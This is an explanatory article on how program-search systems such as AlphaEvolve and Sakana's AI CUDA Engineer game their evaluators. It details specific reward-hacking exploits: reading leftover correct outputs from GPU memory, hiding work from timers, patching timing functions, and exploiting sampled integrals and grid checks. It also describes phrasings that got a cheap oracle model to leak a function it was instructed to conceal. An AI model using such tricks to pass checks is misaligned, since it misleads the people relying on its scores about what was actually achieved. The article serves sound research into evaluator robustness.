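# Do algorithm-discovery systems that game their evaluators confirm predictions about stronger optimizers?

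## What is an algorithm-discovery system, and what does its evaluator measure?

An algorithm-discovery system is software that searches for computer programs. One part writes programs, another runs and scores each one, and the system bases its next attempts on those that scored well. Google DeepMind released two early examples in 2023: AlphaDev, which looked for faster sorting routines in machine code, and FunSearch, which looked for mathematical constructions. The company released AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Tokyo-based Sakana AI built the AI CUDA Engineer to write fast code for graphics processors.

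These systems have made real discoveries. Some have also earned high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring procedure, without making progress on the problem. The AI CUDA Engineer is the best-known case. Writers on AI safety had long expected something like this from any strong optimizer, meaning any process that searches hard for high scores. Do these exploits support the prediction that stronger optimizers will exploit any imperfect measure of what people want? If so, how much of that support applies to AI systems far more capable than present search loops?

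### The loop

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program that solves the problem naively, and an evaluation function that returns scores for every program the system produces, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of eleven mathematicians who worked with the system. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function. The user marks the parts of the code that may change by putting a comment line before and after each block, as described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that introduced the system. The starting code inside the blocks must run, but it can be as crude as a one-line function that returns a constant.

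From there the system repeats six steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from the problem statement, these programs and their scores.
3. A language model, the *generator*, replies with an edit: passages of code to find, and new code to put in their place.
4. The system applies the edit to the parent. The result is a new *candidate*.
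5. The *evaluator*, the automatic procedure built around the user's evaluation function, runs the candidate and returns one or more numbers.
6. The system stores the candidate with its scores, and the loop starts again.

The draw in step 1 favours high scorers but keeps some variety so that the search does not settle too early on one idea. Step 5 often works as a cascade, in which a candidate faces the harder and more compute-intensive tests only after it does well on the easy ones. Bäuerle and colleagues report that a run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Nobody reads most of these programs, and only the evaluator checks every candidate.

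Depending on the problem, a candidate program either constructs a solution or searches for one. Suppose a mathematician wants a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible and no triangles or four-cycles. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why the system searches over programs that generate graphs instead of over the graphs themselves. Many elegant graphs can be described in a short piece of code, while most of the countless mediocre ones cannot. In what the paper calls search mode, the candidate is a program that searches for graphs within a fixed time limit, say 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best graph it finds. One slow call to a language model can then produce a very large amount of fast searching.

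FunSearch ran the same basic loop with a weaker generator and tighter limits. Novikov and colleagues set the two systems side by side:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | a single function, up to 10–20 lines | an entire file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Evaluation of one candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
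| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands suffice |
| Language models | small, with no benefit from larger ones | benefits from the strongest available |
| Context in the prompt | earlier solutions only | rich context and feedback |
| Scores | one | several at once |

*Optimization strength*, or how hard a system optimizes its score, depends on at least the number of candidates sampled and the ability of the generator that produces them. AlphaEvolve takes far fewer samples than FunSearch (fourth row), but each comes from a much better generator, and in search mode a single sample can try millions of constructions against the score. The lower sample count therefore doesn't show that AlphaEvolve searches less hard.

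### Target, proxy and gaming

The *target* of a search is what the people running it want, such as a correct and faster program or a better construction. The search loop works with a score instead, which is called a *proxy* because it stands in for the target and can differ from it. The problem statement describes the target to the generator, but only the score decides which candidates do well. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to a family of mathematical problems, makes this point by noting that changing the evolvable code changes the search strategy, while "changing the harness changes the meaning of the experiment". The harness is the fixed code that runs and scores the candidates.

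*Gaming*, or evaluator exploitation, occurs when a candidate gets a high score through a fault in the evaluator without reaching the target. Bäuerle and colleagues use the more common term reward hacking, and call it a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. Neither term needs to imply intent, because a loop that keeps whatever scores well will also keep candidates that score well through a fault, however they were produced.

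In a made-up example, a team wants a faster version of its sorting routine that still puts any list in order. The evaluator has ten test lists and their correct answers. It starts a clock, runs a candidate routine on all ten lists, stops the clock, and compares the outputs with the answers. If any output is wrong, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the old routine's time, 10 milliseconds, divided by the candidate's time, so the old routine scores 1.

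A legitimate candidate uses a better method for short lists, takes 8 milliseconds and scores 1.25. The gain holds on lists that the team never tested.

Another candidate contains the ten answers, because the team left the test lists in the prompt. It checks the first few numbers of the incoming list and returns the matching answer. This takes 0.1 milliseconds and scores 100, but the candidate fails on any other list. The evaluator still worked as written, since all ten outputs were correct and arrived quickly. This is a *specification loophole*, a difference between what the evaluator measures (speed on these ten lists) and the target (speed on any list).

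Another candidate keeps the old routine but replaces the clock function with one that advances by a thousandth of a millisecond per run. It sorts correctly and still takes 10 milliseconds, but it scores 10,000. This is a *harness exploit*, because the candidate interfered with the evaluator and stopped it from working as written. A candidate can also do this by interfering with the scoring code, its memory or its data types.

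Now suppose the evaluator has no such fault and the search makes no progress. A thousand candidates are all exactly as fast as the old routine, but their measured timings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The best of a thousand timings will be, on average, a little over three standard deviations better than the mean, so the winner will score about 1.06. The surplus is *selection noise*, which is luck or measurement error that ends up in the winning score because the system picks the highest one. Bäuerle and colleagues describe the same effect in AlphaEvolve runs, where the score sometimes creeps upward by chance. The mathematicians in their study looked at the size of each increase to judge whether it could be more than chance and rounding error. In the sorting case, the team can easily remove most of the surplus by timing the winner again, but the candidate with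 the stored answers will score 100 every time until somebody adds a new list.

Without intervention, the loop in this example would rank the candidate with the doctored clock first and then generate new candidates from it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that once one inflated score dominates the choice of parents, the trick behind it spreads through the population and the rest of the search becomes meaningless.

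Real cases similar to the invented one predate language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs by random variation and selection. In one, a system named GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as being in order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with target files on disk. One program deleted the files, and the test code then gave every program in the population a perfect score.

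The empty list is a specification loophole, and the deletion is a harness exploit. Lehman and colleagues similarly distinguish misspecified fitness functions from previously unknown bugs, but they put the deleted files in the first group, so the categories are less distinct than the labels suggest. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for AI coding agents, blocks shortcuts under headings that include a comparable pair, "tampering with the grader" and "passing checks without doing the work".

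AlphaEvolve's fixed evaluation function rules out the crudest harness exploit, editing the scoring code, but it does not rule out every exploit. The evaluator has to run a candidate program to score it, and a program that runs in the same process as the evaluator can reach the evaluator's clock, its memory and the functions it calls. *Multi-step SWE* therefore runs submitted code under a restricted account that can neither read the expected outputs nor write to the file that holds the reward. Even the ban on edits depends on the implementation. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports that in OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, the routine that applies edits does not confine them to the blocks marked for editing.

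### Kinds of evaluator

*ThetaEvolve* (2025), a later system that follows the same pattern, requires the user to first design "an unhackable evaluator" by hand. How realistic this is depends largely on the kind of evaluator the problem allows.

The safest kind is an *exact evaluator*, which checks the whole stated condition with no sampling, rounding error or judgement by a model. For the 50-point graph, a short program can check every triple and every possible four-cycle, then count the edges. AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication also uses an exact evaluator. A method that multiplies two matrices with *r* multiplications of single numbers corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of *r* simple terms. The candidates find such sums by numerical approximation, so a sum that is only close to the array could be accepted as correct. To prevent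 this, Novikov and colleagues have the evaluator round every entry in the terms to the nearest integer or half-integer, then check whether the sum reproduces the array exactly. An exact evaluator can still contain a bug or check the wrong condition, but it leaves no untested cases for a candidate to exploit.

Most software has no such check, because nobody can run a sorting routine on every possible list. The evaluator instead runs a finite set of tests and measures nothing outside it. Small choices in how those tests are scored also matter. One task in *Multi-step SWE* asks for a program that works out the layout of web pages. A program that always gave the same value for one property would be right about that property for most elements of a page, so the task gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct.

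Numerical approximation causes a similar problem in mathematics. A problem may require a function to be positive everywhere, while the evaluator checks it at only a thousand points, for example. A function that dips below zero only between those points would pass. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this in practice and call such an evaluator leaky. Evaluators also need tolerances because decimal arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines, so they have to accept answers that are close but not exact.

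Evaluators that score speed combine correctness tests with timing, as in the sorting example. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, describes a careful version for programs that run on graphics processors. His harness discards three warm-up runs, times ten more and takes the median, then does this three times and takes the median of the results. It expresses the speed at each tested problem size as a fraction of the maximum the hardware could sustain, and averages the fractions. It then multiplies the average by a correctness flag of 0 or 1 for each size, so one wrong output reduces the whole score to zero. The medians remove most of the measurement error, but the score gives no information about problem sizes that the harness never tests.

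Finally, a language model can act as the judge. AlphaEvolve allows this for qualities that are hard to write down as code, such as a program's simplicity, and the grades can be used alongside the other scores or to discard candidates. Users have no written rule to inspect, and the judge's errors are hard to list in advance. Georgiev and colleagues report that their searches exploited unreliable answers from cheap models, among other weak points.

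### Superhuman at one task

People call these systems superhuman, which is right in a limited sense, because on certain single tasks they have beaten the best published result. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needs 49 and nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement of the system, credits it with a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that a year later the company was using the system regularly in the design of its AI chips. It has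 been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

The evaluator also makes these systems narrow. AlphaEvolve can work only on problems whose solutions a machine can grade, which excludes anything that needs a laboratory experiment done by hand. Each new problem needs a new evaluation function, and a person has to decide what it should reward. Even in mathematics, Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best when the score improves smoothly and the answer is within reach of known techniques. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

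It also depends on guidance from its users. In one experiment, the task was to find small sets of points with a certain geometric property in a finite plane of *q*² points. With no hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it that sets could leave out about *q*^(3/2) points, which is far more than *q* log *q* when *q* is large. It immediately found sets that left out a number of points of that order, and in time it matched the known result.

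## How did the AI CUDA Engineer cheat its benchmark, and did later kernel searches do the same?

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, where thousands of copies work on different pieces of the data at once. Developers write kernels for Nvidia's processors in CUDA, the company's programming platform. Most AI researchers don't need to write kernels, because they use PyTorch, a Python library whose operations call kernels written by specialists. A kernel written for a specific job can still be faster, often because it *fuses* several operations into one and avoids slow memory accesses. Few people write such kernels well and demand for GPU time is enormous, so automating the search for faster kernels is attractive. Kernels also seem easy to score, since a machine can check whether a program gives the right answer and how long it takes.

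### How a kernel benchmark keeps score

Sakana AI used KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task is a short PyTorch program, the *reference*, with inputs of a fixed size. One hundred tasks consist of a single operation (level 1), another hundred chain a few operations together (level 2), and the last fifty are complete neural networks (level 3). To score a candidate kernel, the evaluator does four things:

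1. It runs the reference and the candidate on the same random input.
2. It compares the two outputs number by number and accepts the candidate if the differences stay within a small tolerance.
3. It times both programs.
4. It divides the reference's time by the candidate's. The result is the *speed-up*, so a score of 2 means twice as fast.

A kernel's speed-up depends on the reference as much as on the kernel itself. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports a kernel for layer normalization, a common step in neural networks, with a speed-up of 7.84 over ordinary PyTorch. Against code optimized by PyTorch's automatic compiler, the same kernel scored 0.69, so it was slower. Neither measurement involved cheating, but only the comparison with ordinary PyTorch makes the kernel look good.

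### What Sakana built and claimed

Sakana's report on the AI CUDA Engineer is dated 20 February 2025. The system works in four stages. First, a language model rewrites the PyTorch program as a plain function with all its parameters spelled out. Second, it translates the function into a CUDA kernel, and the system feeds back compiler errors and wrong outputs until the translation works or the attempts run out. The third stage is an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's but much smaller. The system prompts language models with up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and they propose four new ones. Ten rounds produce 40 candidates per task. Finally, the system archives its kernels and adds related ones to the prompt when it starts a new task. A finished kernel cost about $15 in model fees.

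The announcement, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), promised speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch. But Lange and colleagues report a median speed-up of only 1.34x across all 250 tasks, and 1.52x on the 186 tasks where their best kernel at least matched PyTorch.

A few kernels had very large reported speed-ups. A three-dimensional convolution followed by normalization and averaging scored a speed-up of 112, a longer chain of operations scored 84, and multiplication by a diagonal matrix scored 57. These three scores raise the average over 250 tasks by one point but barely change the median. The team wrote that it had checked its top kernels for accuracy on a range of inputs and had looked for exploitative or trivial code.

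### A correct answer left in memory

Outside users soon found kernels that had passed the correctness test without computing the answer. Their explanation was that the kernels reused memory that still held earlier results. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a paper on a later kernel-writing agent, describes the general form of this exploit and credits earlier kernel research with exposing it. It needs no access to the scoring code:

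1. The evaluator runs the reference, and the correct output ends up in a block of GPU memory.
2. The evaluator releases a block that holds this output, for instance because it has already made a copy. Releasing a block does not erase it. PyTorch keeps the block in a pool for the next program that asks for one of that size.
3. The candidate asks for a block to hold its own output and does not ask for it to be cleared first. Programmers do this all the time, since a proper kernel overwrites every entry anyway. The pool supplies the block with the correct answer in it.
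4. The candidate's kernel writes only part of the output, or nothing at all.
5. The evaluator compares the contents of the block with the correct answer. They match, because they are the correct answer.

In an example with invented timings, the reference takes 1 millisecond. A good kernel might take 0.8 milliseconds and score 1.25. A kernel that does no work might take 0.01 milliseconds just to start and stop, and it would score 100. On a task where the reference takes 10 milliseconds, the same empty kernel would score 1,000. The fake speed-up is therefore largest on the tasks where the kernel skips the most work.

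This is a harness exploit in the sense used above, because the leftover contents of the evaluator's memory let the candidate pass the check. A kernel with an ordinary bug that leaves part of its output unwritten can pass this way if that memory already holds the right numbers.

Sakana acknowledged the problem in a post on X on 22 February, two days after the date on the report. In the post, preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanked @main_horse for testing the kernels and said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". The current version of the report includes the same admission but uses the phrase "in a small percentage of cases", and neither phrase gives a count.

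Other users retested the speed, and one measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a large gain, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a reposted news report from that week. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, attributed the result to a subtle bug in Sakana's original code. The retest refuted the idea that the system could make AI training a hundred times faster. But the news report's conclusion that the system "didn't work" goes too far, because a retest of one extreme claim tells us little about the many kernels with a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5.

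In its statement, Sakana also admitted that the system had found further exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized to its readers, promised a revised paper, and said it had made its evaluation and timing code more robust "to eliminate many of such loopholes" (quoted in a later editors' addition to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Sakana was right to say "many" rather than "all", because closing the memory loophole did not fix the faulty tasks.

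### Tasks that reward a shortcut

Some of those faults were public before Sakana's announcement. On 14 February 2025, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a study of automated kernel writing that found about 40 of the KernelBench tasks problematic. Sakana's February report cites the study, but the team used the tasks unfiltered to keep its results comparable with earlier ones.

In a September follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 200 tasks in levels 1 and 2 and listed nearly 90 as compromised. They rejected a task if its correct outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because rounding errors can then hide a wrong answer. With a generous enough tolerance, a kernel that returns only zeros would pass such a task. They also rejected tasks whose output was nearly uniform or hardly changed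 with the input. The last test, which accounts for most of the list, used a language model to look for reference implementations that do unnecessary work.

Two of their examples show how different these faults can be. In the diagonal-matrix task, the reference uses the general method to multiply a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. Nearly all entries of a diagonal matrix are zero, so almost every multiplication is by zero. The search's kernel multiplies each row of the ordinary matrix by a single number, and scores 51. It gives the right answer for every input, and any competent programmer would have written the calculation this way. Lange and colleagues call it a cheating kernel. I would call it a good kernel with a meaningless score, because the 51 measures how wasteful the reference is. The result still counts as a specification loophole if the target is to beat a sensible implementation.

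The other example is a chain that includes softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. An earlier step averages the data down to a single number at each position, so softmax always returns 1. The later steps treat every position alike, so the correct output is the same constant everywhere, whatever the input. The winning kernel fills in that constant and scores 124. Its code still contains the loops for the expensive convolution, but nothing uses their result, so the CUDA compiler can drop them. Here too the output is correct, and testing with other random inputs would not expose the shortcut. The people who set the task wanted a fast convolution, but the output they specified can be produced without one.

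These faults explain much of the February announcement. Six of the eight kernels the report highlights from levels 1 and 2 are for tasks on the September list, including the three with speed-ups of 57, 84 and 112 times.

The evolutionary search contributed surprisingly little to those three kernels. In the February results, they already had speed-ups of 40, 59 and 112 after the translation stage, in which the model was prompted for a correct kernel with no mention of speed. Ten rounds of search then raised the first two to 57 and 84. For the third, the report gives conflicting results after the search, from 85 to 129. On these tasks, a language model that simplified the calculation was enough to separate the score from the target without hard optimization, and the benchmark counted the simplification as a record speed-up.

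To see how much the faulty tasks mattered overall, Lange and colleagues ran an updated version of their system, with newer language models, on all 200 tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when the compromised tasks were excluded. The lower figure is the best available estimate of what this kind of search achieves on KernelBench when the tasks are sound, though it isn't a correction of the February results, because both the system and the set of tasks had changed.

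The same paper introduces a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several input sizes and several sets of starting values, measures time in more than one way, and includes the backward pass, a calculation needed to train neural networks. On its tasks, the system reached speed-ups of up to 2.5 times in the forward pass and smaller ones in the backward pass. However, the search had optimized speed for one input size, and when the team tried others, the kernels for layer normalization and for a small network layer lost part of their advantage. A kernel for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept its advantage.

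### The same faults in other searches

CUDA-L1, from a team called DeepReinforce, ran into a different fault on the same benchmark. It stores fast kernels for later prompts and also uses reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to write similar code. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, claimed an average speed-up of 17.7x across the 250 tasks, with a peak of 449x.

Most of that average came from mismeasured time. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. KernelBench's timer places a start marker and an end marker in the main stream and measures the time between them. In 82 of the 250 cases, or 32.8 per cent, the generated code put work in additional streams it had created. The GPU then reached the end marker before that work had finished, leaving it unmeasured. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a later benchmark, points out that such a timer records little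 more than the time needed to launch the work, and that the code may still pass the correctness check because the work has finished by the time the check runs.

Li and colleagues documented three more exploits:

- Some code returned an object that looked like a finished result but held only the inputs. The multiplication took place when the correctness check asked for the numbers, after the clock had stopped. Users on GitHub spotted this one.
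- Some code reduced the size of the problem, for example by processing a smaller batch of data.
- Some code stored earlier results under the memory address of the input, and returned the old result when a new input had the same address. That should fail, but in a few cases the old and new results were close enough for the tolerance.

The team changed the timer to wait for every stream and added checks against the other tricks. The average speed-up is now 3.12 and the median 1.42, and 226 of the 250 kernels still beat the reference by more than 1 per cent. The average is probably still too high, since it includes a speed-up of 64 on the diagonal-matrix task, which Sakana's team had rejected because of its wasteful reference.

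Neither case gives a rate for a benchmark that was built with such exploits in mind. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) does. Its checks rejected 589 submissions by an AI agent, 14.5 per cent of the total, and the four most common exploits were these:

| Exploit | What the submission does | Submissions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | calculates with less exact numbers than the task requires, then converts the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
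| Patched timer | replaces the timing function so that it reports a shorter time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hidden stream | moves work to a stream that the timer does not cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored output | saves the correct result during the check and replays it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

The checks found 134 cases of a patched timer, the same exploit as the doctored clock in the invented sorting example. Lowering precision is less serious, because the kernel still does the computation and its output falls within the tolerance. These counts include only the exploits that the checks caught, so the true share could be higher.

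Other systems failed less dramatically, by not writing a real kernel. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on KernelBench. In early experiments with a small model, the generated code often just called the PyTorch reference, or fell back on it if the new kernel failed. This brings no speed-up, but it passes the correctness test, which is the only way a model that can't yet write a working kernel can earn reward. The team then switched to a larger model, which wrote kernels for the easy operations but left the convolution, the part worth optimizing, to PyTorch, until the team gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own functions. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports similar behaviour from a much stronger model, including programs that define a kernel but never run it, or run it and discard its output.

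In these cases, the small model gamed most crudely, because it was too weak to score legitimately. That fits poorly with a simple rule that gaming increases with ability, although the larger model's gaming was harder to spot.

Researchers have since built stricter benchmarks to measure how much of the progress is real. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) adds hidden tests and compares kernels with a faster reference, which uses a reduced-precision number format called TF32. It also drops three degenerate tasks, including the convolution task behind Sakana's 112-fold speed-up. Across five models, 453 kernels passed the hidden tests and still beat the faster reference. Many gains are therefore real, though the team did not rely on the tests alone and had two language models audit the code of these kernels.

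*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) reports that 73.8 per cent of its KernelBench optimizations improved the score on evaluations the agents could see but not on a more realistic set that the researchers held back. The study calls all of these reward hacking, but its measure is broader than gaming as defined here. It would include a kernel that merely suits the visible input sizes, and might include a lucky timing. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 14.5 per cent in *SOL-ExecBench*, which counts specific, identified tricks.

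At least one result points in the other direction. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) follows a line of agents that repeatedly rewrote their own supporting code, with selection based on a grade from tasks other than kernel writing. The researchers then tested the agents on 38 kernel-writing cases that had played no part in the selection. The share of cases with reward hacking fell from earlier to later agents, although the grade had never measured it. The researchers could not identify which rewrites caused the drop.

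## What loopholes has AlphaEvolve found?

AlphaEvolve's searches found loopholes in mathematics, where cheating looks harder than in kernel writing because there is no timing measurement to exploit and a short program can often check an answer exactly. In a November 2025 paper, Georgiev, Terence Tao and two colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon".

The team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23 of them, equalled it in 36 and fell short in 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the team's four members, said that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. The team needed a day or two, often working outside its own fields.

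Setting up a problem, including its evaluator, took at most a few hours on average, and evaluators written that quickly are likely to have loopholes. The paper also covers failures and experiments that the team tried only briefly, so it includes mishaps that a paper about successes would leave out. But it mentions exploits where they came up without counting them, so it doesn't show how often they occurred.

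### An impossible score on the first problem

The clearest mathematical case comes from the first problem the team tackled, which was to find how large a certain ratio can be for a function *f*. Shifting *f* by a distance *t*, multiplying the shifted copy by the original and integrating measures how much the two overlap. The ratio is the smallest overlap for any shift between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the integral of |*f*|. Mathematicians knew of a function that reaches 0.37 and had proved that no function can exceed 0.411.

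The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function. The evaluator estimated the integrals from the function's values at a finite number of points. Every time, the search eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited this estimate and got an impossibly high score. A ratio above 0.411 contradicts the proof, so it can only come from an error in the evaluator.

Such an error could arise because a numerical integral depends only on the sampled points. If the function has a tall, thin spike at one of them, the estimate treats the spike as if it were as wide as the gap between samples, although its true area is close to zero. A function whose spikes inflate the estimated overlap more than the estimated integral of |*f*| therefore gets a falsely high ratio.

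Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. An evaluator could then not miss a spike between samples, because the integral of a step function is a plain sum and the overlap changes linearly between shifts by whole numbers of steps. It can find the lowest overlap by checking only those shifts and the two ends of the range.

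The team used step functions on the closely related problems, and AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds on all of them. One of these problems is to find how closely a function's overlap with its own mirror image can resemble a flat block, on a scale where 1 would be perfect. The record before the project was about 0.889. AlphaEvolve raised it to 0.896 in a quick experiment, and two other researchers then independently reached about 0.902. In a longer search, AlphaEvolve reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps, so jagged that the researchers found it difficult to plot. This result is a record rather than an artefact only because of how the evaluator computed the integrals. The function's irregular shape looks much like that of the cheating functions, and anyone who had just seen those might have rejected this one too.

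### Below zero between the grid points

A small example shows how much a search can gain from the leaky sign checks mentioned earlier. Suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the lowest possible average. The correct answer is the function that is zero everywhere, with an average of 0. The evaluator checks the sign at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the score is the negative of the average.

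A candidate submits

*f*(*x*) = −100 sin²(10π*x*).

The sine is zero at every multiple of 0.1, so *f* is zero there and passes the check, but *f* is negative everywhere else. Its average is −50, so it scores 50, and replacing 100 with a million raises the score to 500,000. Adding grid points doesn't close the loophole. If the evaluator checks every thousandth, replacing 10π with 1,000π lets *f* pass again.

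Restricting the candidates helps. Suppose each must be a parabola of the form (*x* − *c*)² − *m*, with *c* inside the interval, and its score is *m*. The parabola falls to −*m* at *x* = *c*, so the highest valid score is 0. But if *c* is halfway between two grid points, the nearest checks are 0.05 away, and the parabola passes as long as *m* is no more than 0.05², or 0.0025. With a grid of hundredths, the false gain shrinks to 0.000025. Even that is larger than AlphaEvolve's genuine improvement on one of the 67 problems, Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which was only about 0.000003.

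The same difficulty affected a problem about uncertainty principles, which limit how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be confined. The candidate was a polynomial multiplied by a bell curve, and it scored better the closer its last sign change was to zero. AlphaEvolve chose the positions of *double roots*, where the curve touches zero and turns back without crossing. If rounding errors hide a tiny crossing at a distant double root, the evaluator returns a last sign change near zero when the real one is far out, and the claimed bound is invalid.

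The team tried two evaluators for this problem. One used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every number, and was fast but exploitable. The other used exact fractions and was slower. For a related problem about packing spheres, the researchers had to use extended precision and exact fractions. Each candidate gets a fixed amount of time, so a slower evaluator leaves less time for searching. In one case the team went beyond numerical checks and had another AI system write a machine-checked proof of the result.

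### Points that almost coincide

Erdős also asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. *math discovery at scale*, a repost of Tao's blog entry on the project, uses this problem to illustrate his remark that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the team's code. The first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal.

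That tolerance makes the problem trivial. Suppose a polygon has five vertices very close together near each corner of a triangle, on a slight curve that keeps the polygon convex. From any of the fifteen vertices, the five at another corner are all almost equally far away, so the polygon passes without providing any evidence about Erdős's question.

The team then changed the score. It scaled each polygon to the same overall size and divided the error at each vertex by the square of the shortest side. A shortest side of 0.001 multiplies the error by a million, so crowding the points together no longer improves the score. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons, already known to mathematicians, in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, but it never found one in which every vertex has four.

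In other problems, the researchers seem to have blocked the loophole in advance. One such problem is to find how many infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch each other. Two of them touch when their axes are 2 apart. For nearly parallel axes, the usual distance formula divides one tiny number by another, so rounding errors can dominate the result. The evaluator therefore required all contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of 100. AlphaEvolve found seven touching cylinders with an error of about 10⁻²³, which agrees with an earlier proof that seven is possible. With eight, it never got the error below 0.003.

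Closing the loophole made this failure informative, because a search that could use nearly parallel cylinders might have reported a solution even if none exists. There is good reason to doubt that one does, since eight cylinders would have to satisfy 28 conditions with only 26 adjustable numbers.

One failed search led the researchers to discover their own mistake. They believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality hold for all polynomials whose roots add up to zero, and they asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out every other pair. It couldn't rule out all of them. The team then found that it had overlooked a consequence of the condition on the roots and conjectured two corrected inequalities, both of which another mathematician has since proved. If the evaluator had had a loophole, AlphaEvolve could have appeared to rule out the remaining pairs,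 which would have seemed to confirm the mistake.

### Exploits in plain English

Georgiev and colleagues also ran two experiments that let the evolved programs call language models. They describe these experiments as somewhat artificial, and both produced exploits that needed no numerical trick.

The first was a guessing game in which a program earned 1,000 units of play money for each hidden function it identified. It could pay 1 unit to learn the function's value at a point. For 10 units, it could either ask a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function, or consult a second model that did not. The game ended after five wrong answers. The roughly one hundred hidden functions ranged from straight lines to elaborate combinations that few mathematicians would recognize.

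At first the search produced the kind of program the team had hoped for. The program queried the oracle about properties of the function, such as whether it was periodic or a polynomial, then passed the answers and a few sampled values to the second model, which wrote code to find the exact formula.

But scoring a single program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the team could afford only a very cheap model in that role. Its instructions were never to reveal the function, but certain phrasings led it to repeat the function in its reply while explaining whether the function had the property in question. Once the search had found such a phrasing, the best programs were the ones that got the oracle to reveal the function fastest.

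The researchers then restricted the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as a "yes". This stopped the leak, which had accounted for some of the earlier success, but the cheap oracle often gave wrong answers, especially to difficult questions. The resulting programs still beat programs that had no access to language models, though they were less reliable than the team had hoped.

The second experiment was a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of three doors, which hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth and one always lies. The third tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind the first door. A program may ask two yes/no questions before it opens a door, and its score is its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average.

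Within minutes of beating the random strategy, the search found a logically perfect one, which locates the $110 every time. It uses the classic device of asking a guard what he *would* answer to a certain question. A liar has to lie about his own lie, so he gives the same answer as a truthful guard.

In practice this strategy earned only $83 on average. Each program needed 72 calls, so cheap language models played the guards, and these models could not reliably work out a question nested inside another. The missing $27 a game totals $972 over the 36 games, the same loss as winning nothing in about nine of them.

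In its notes, the generator attributed the problem to the guards' comprehension, not the strategy's logic. It first reworded the question to make it easier to follow, and those versions earned $93 and $94. Up to this point, the programs were still solving the puzzle.

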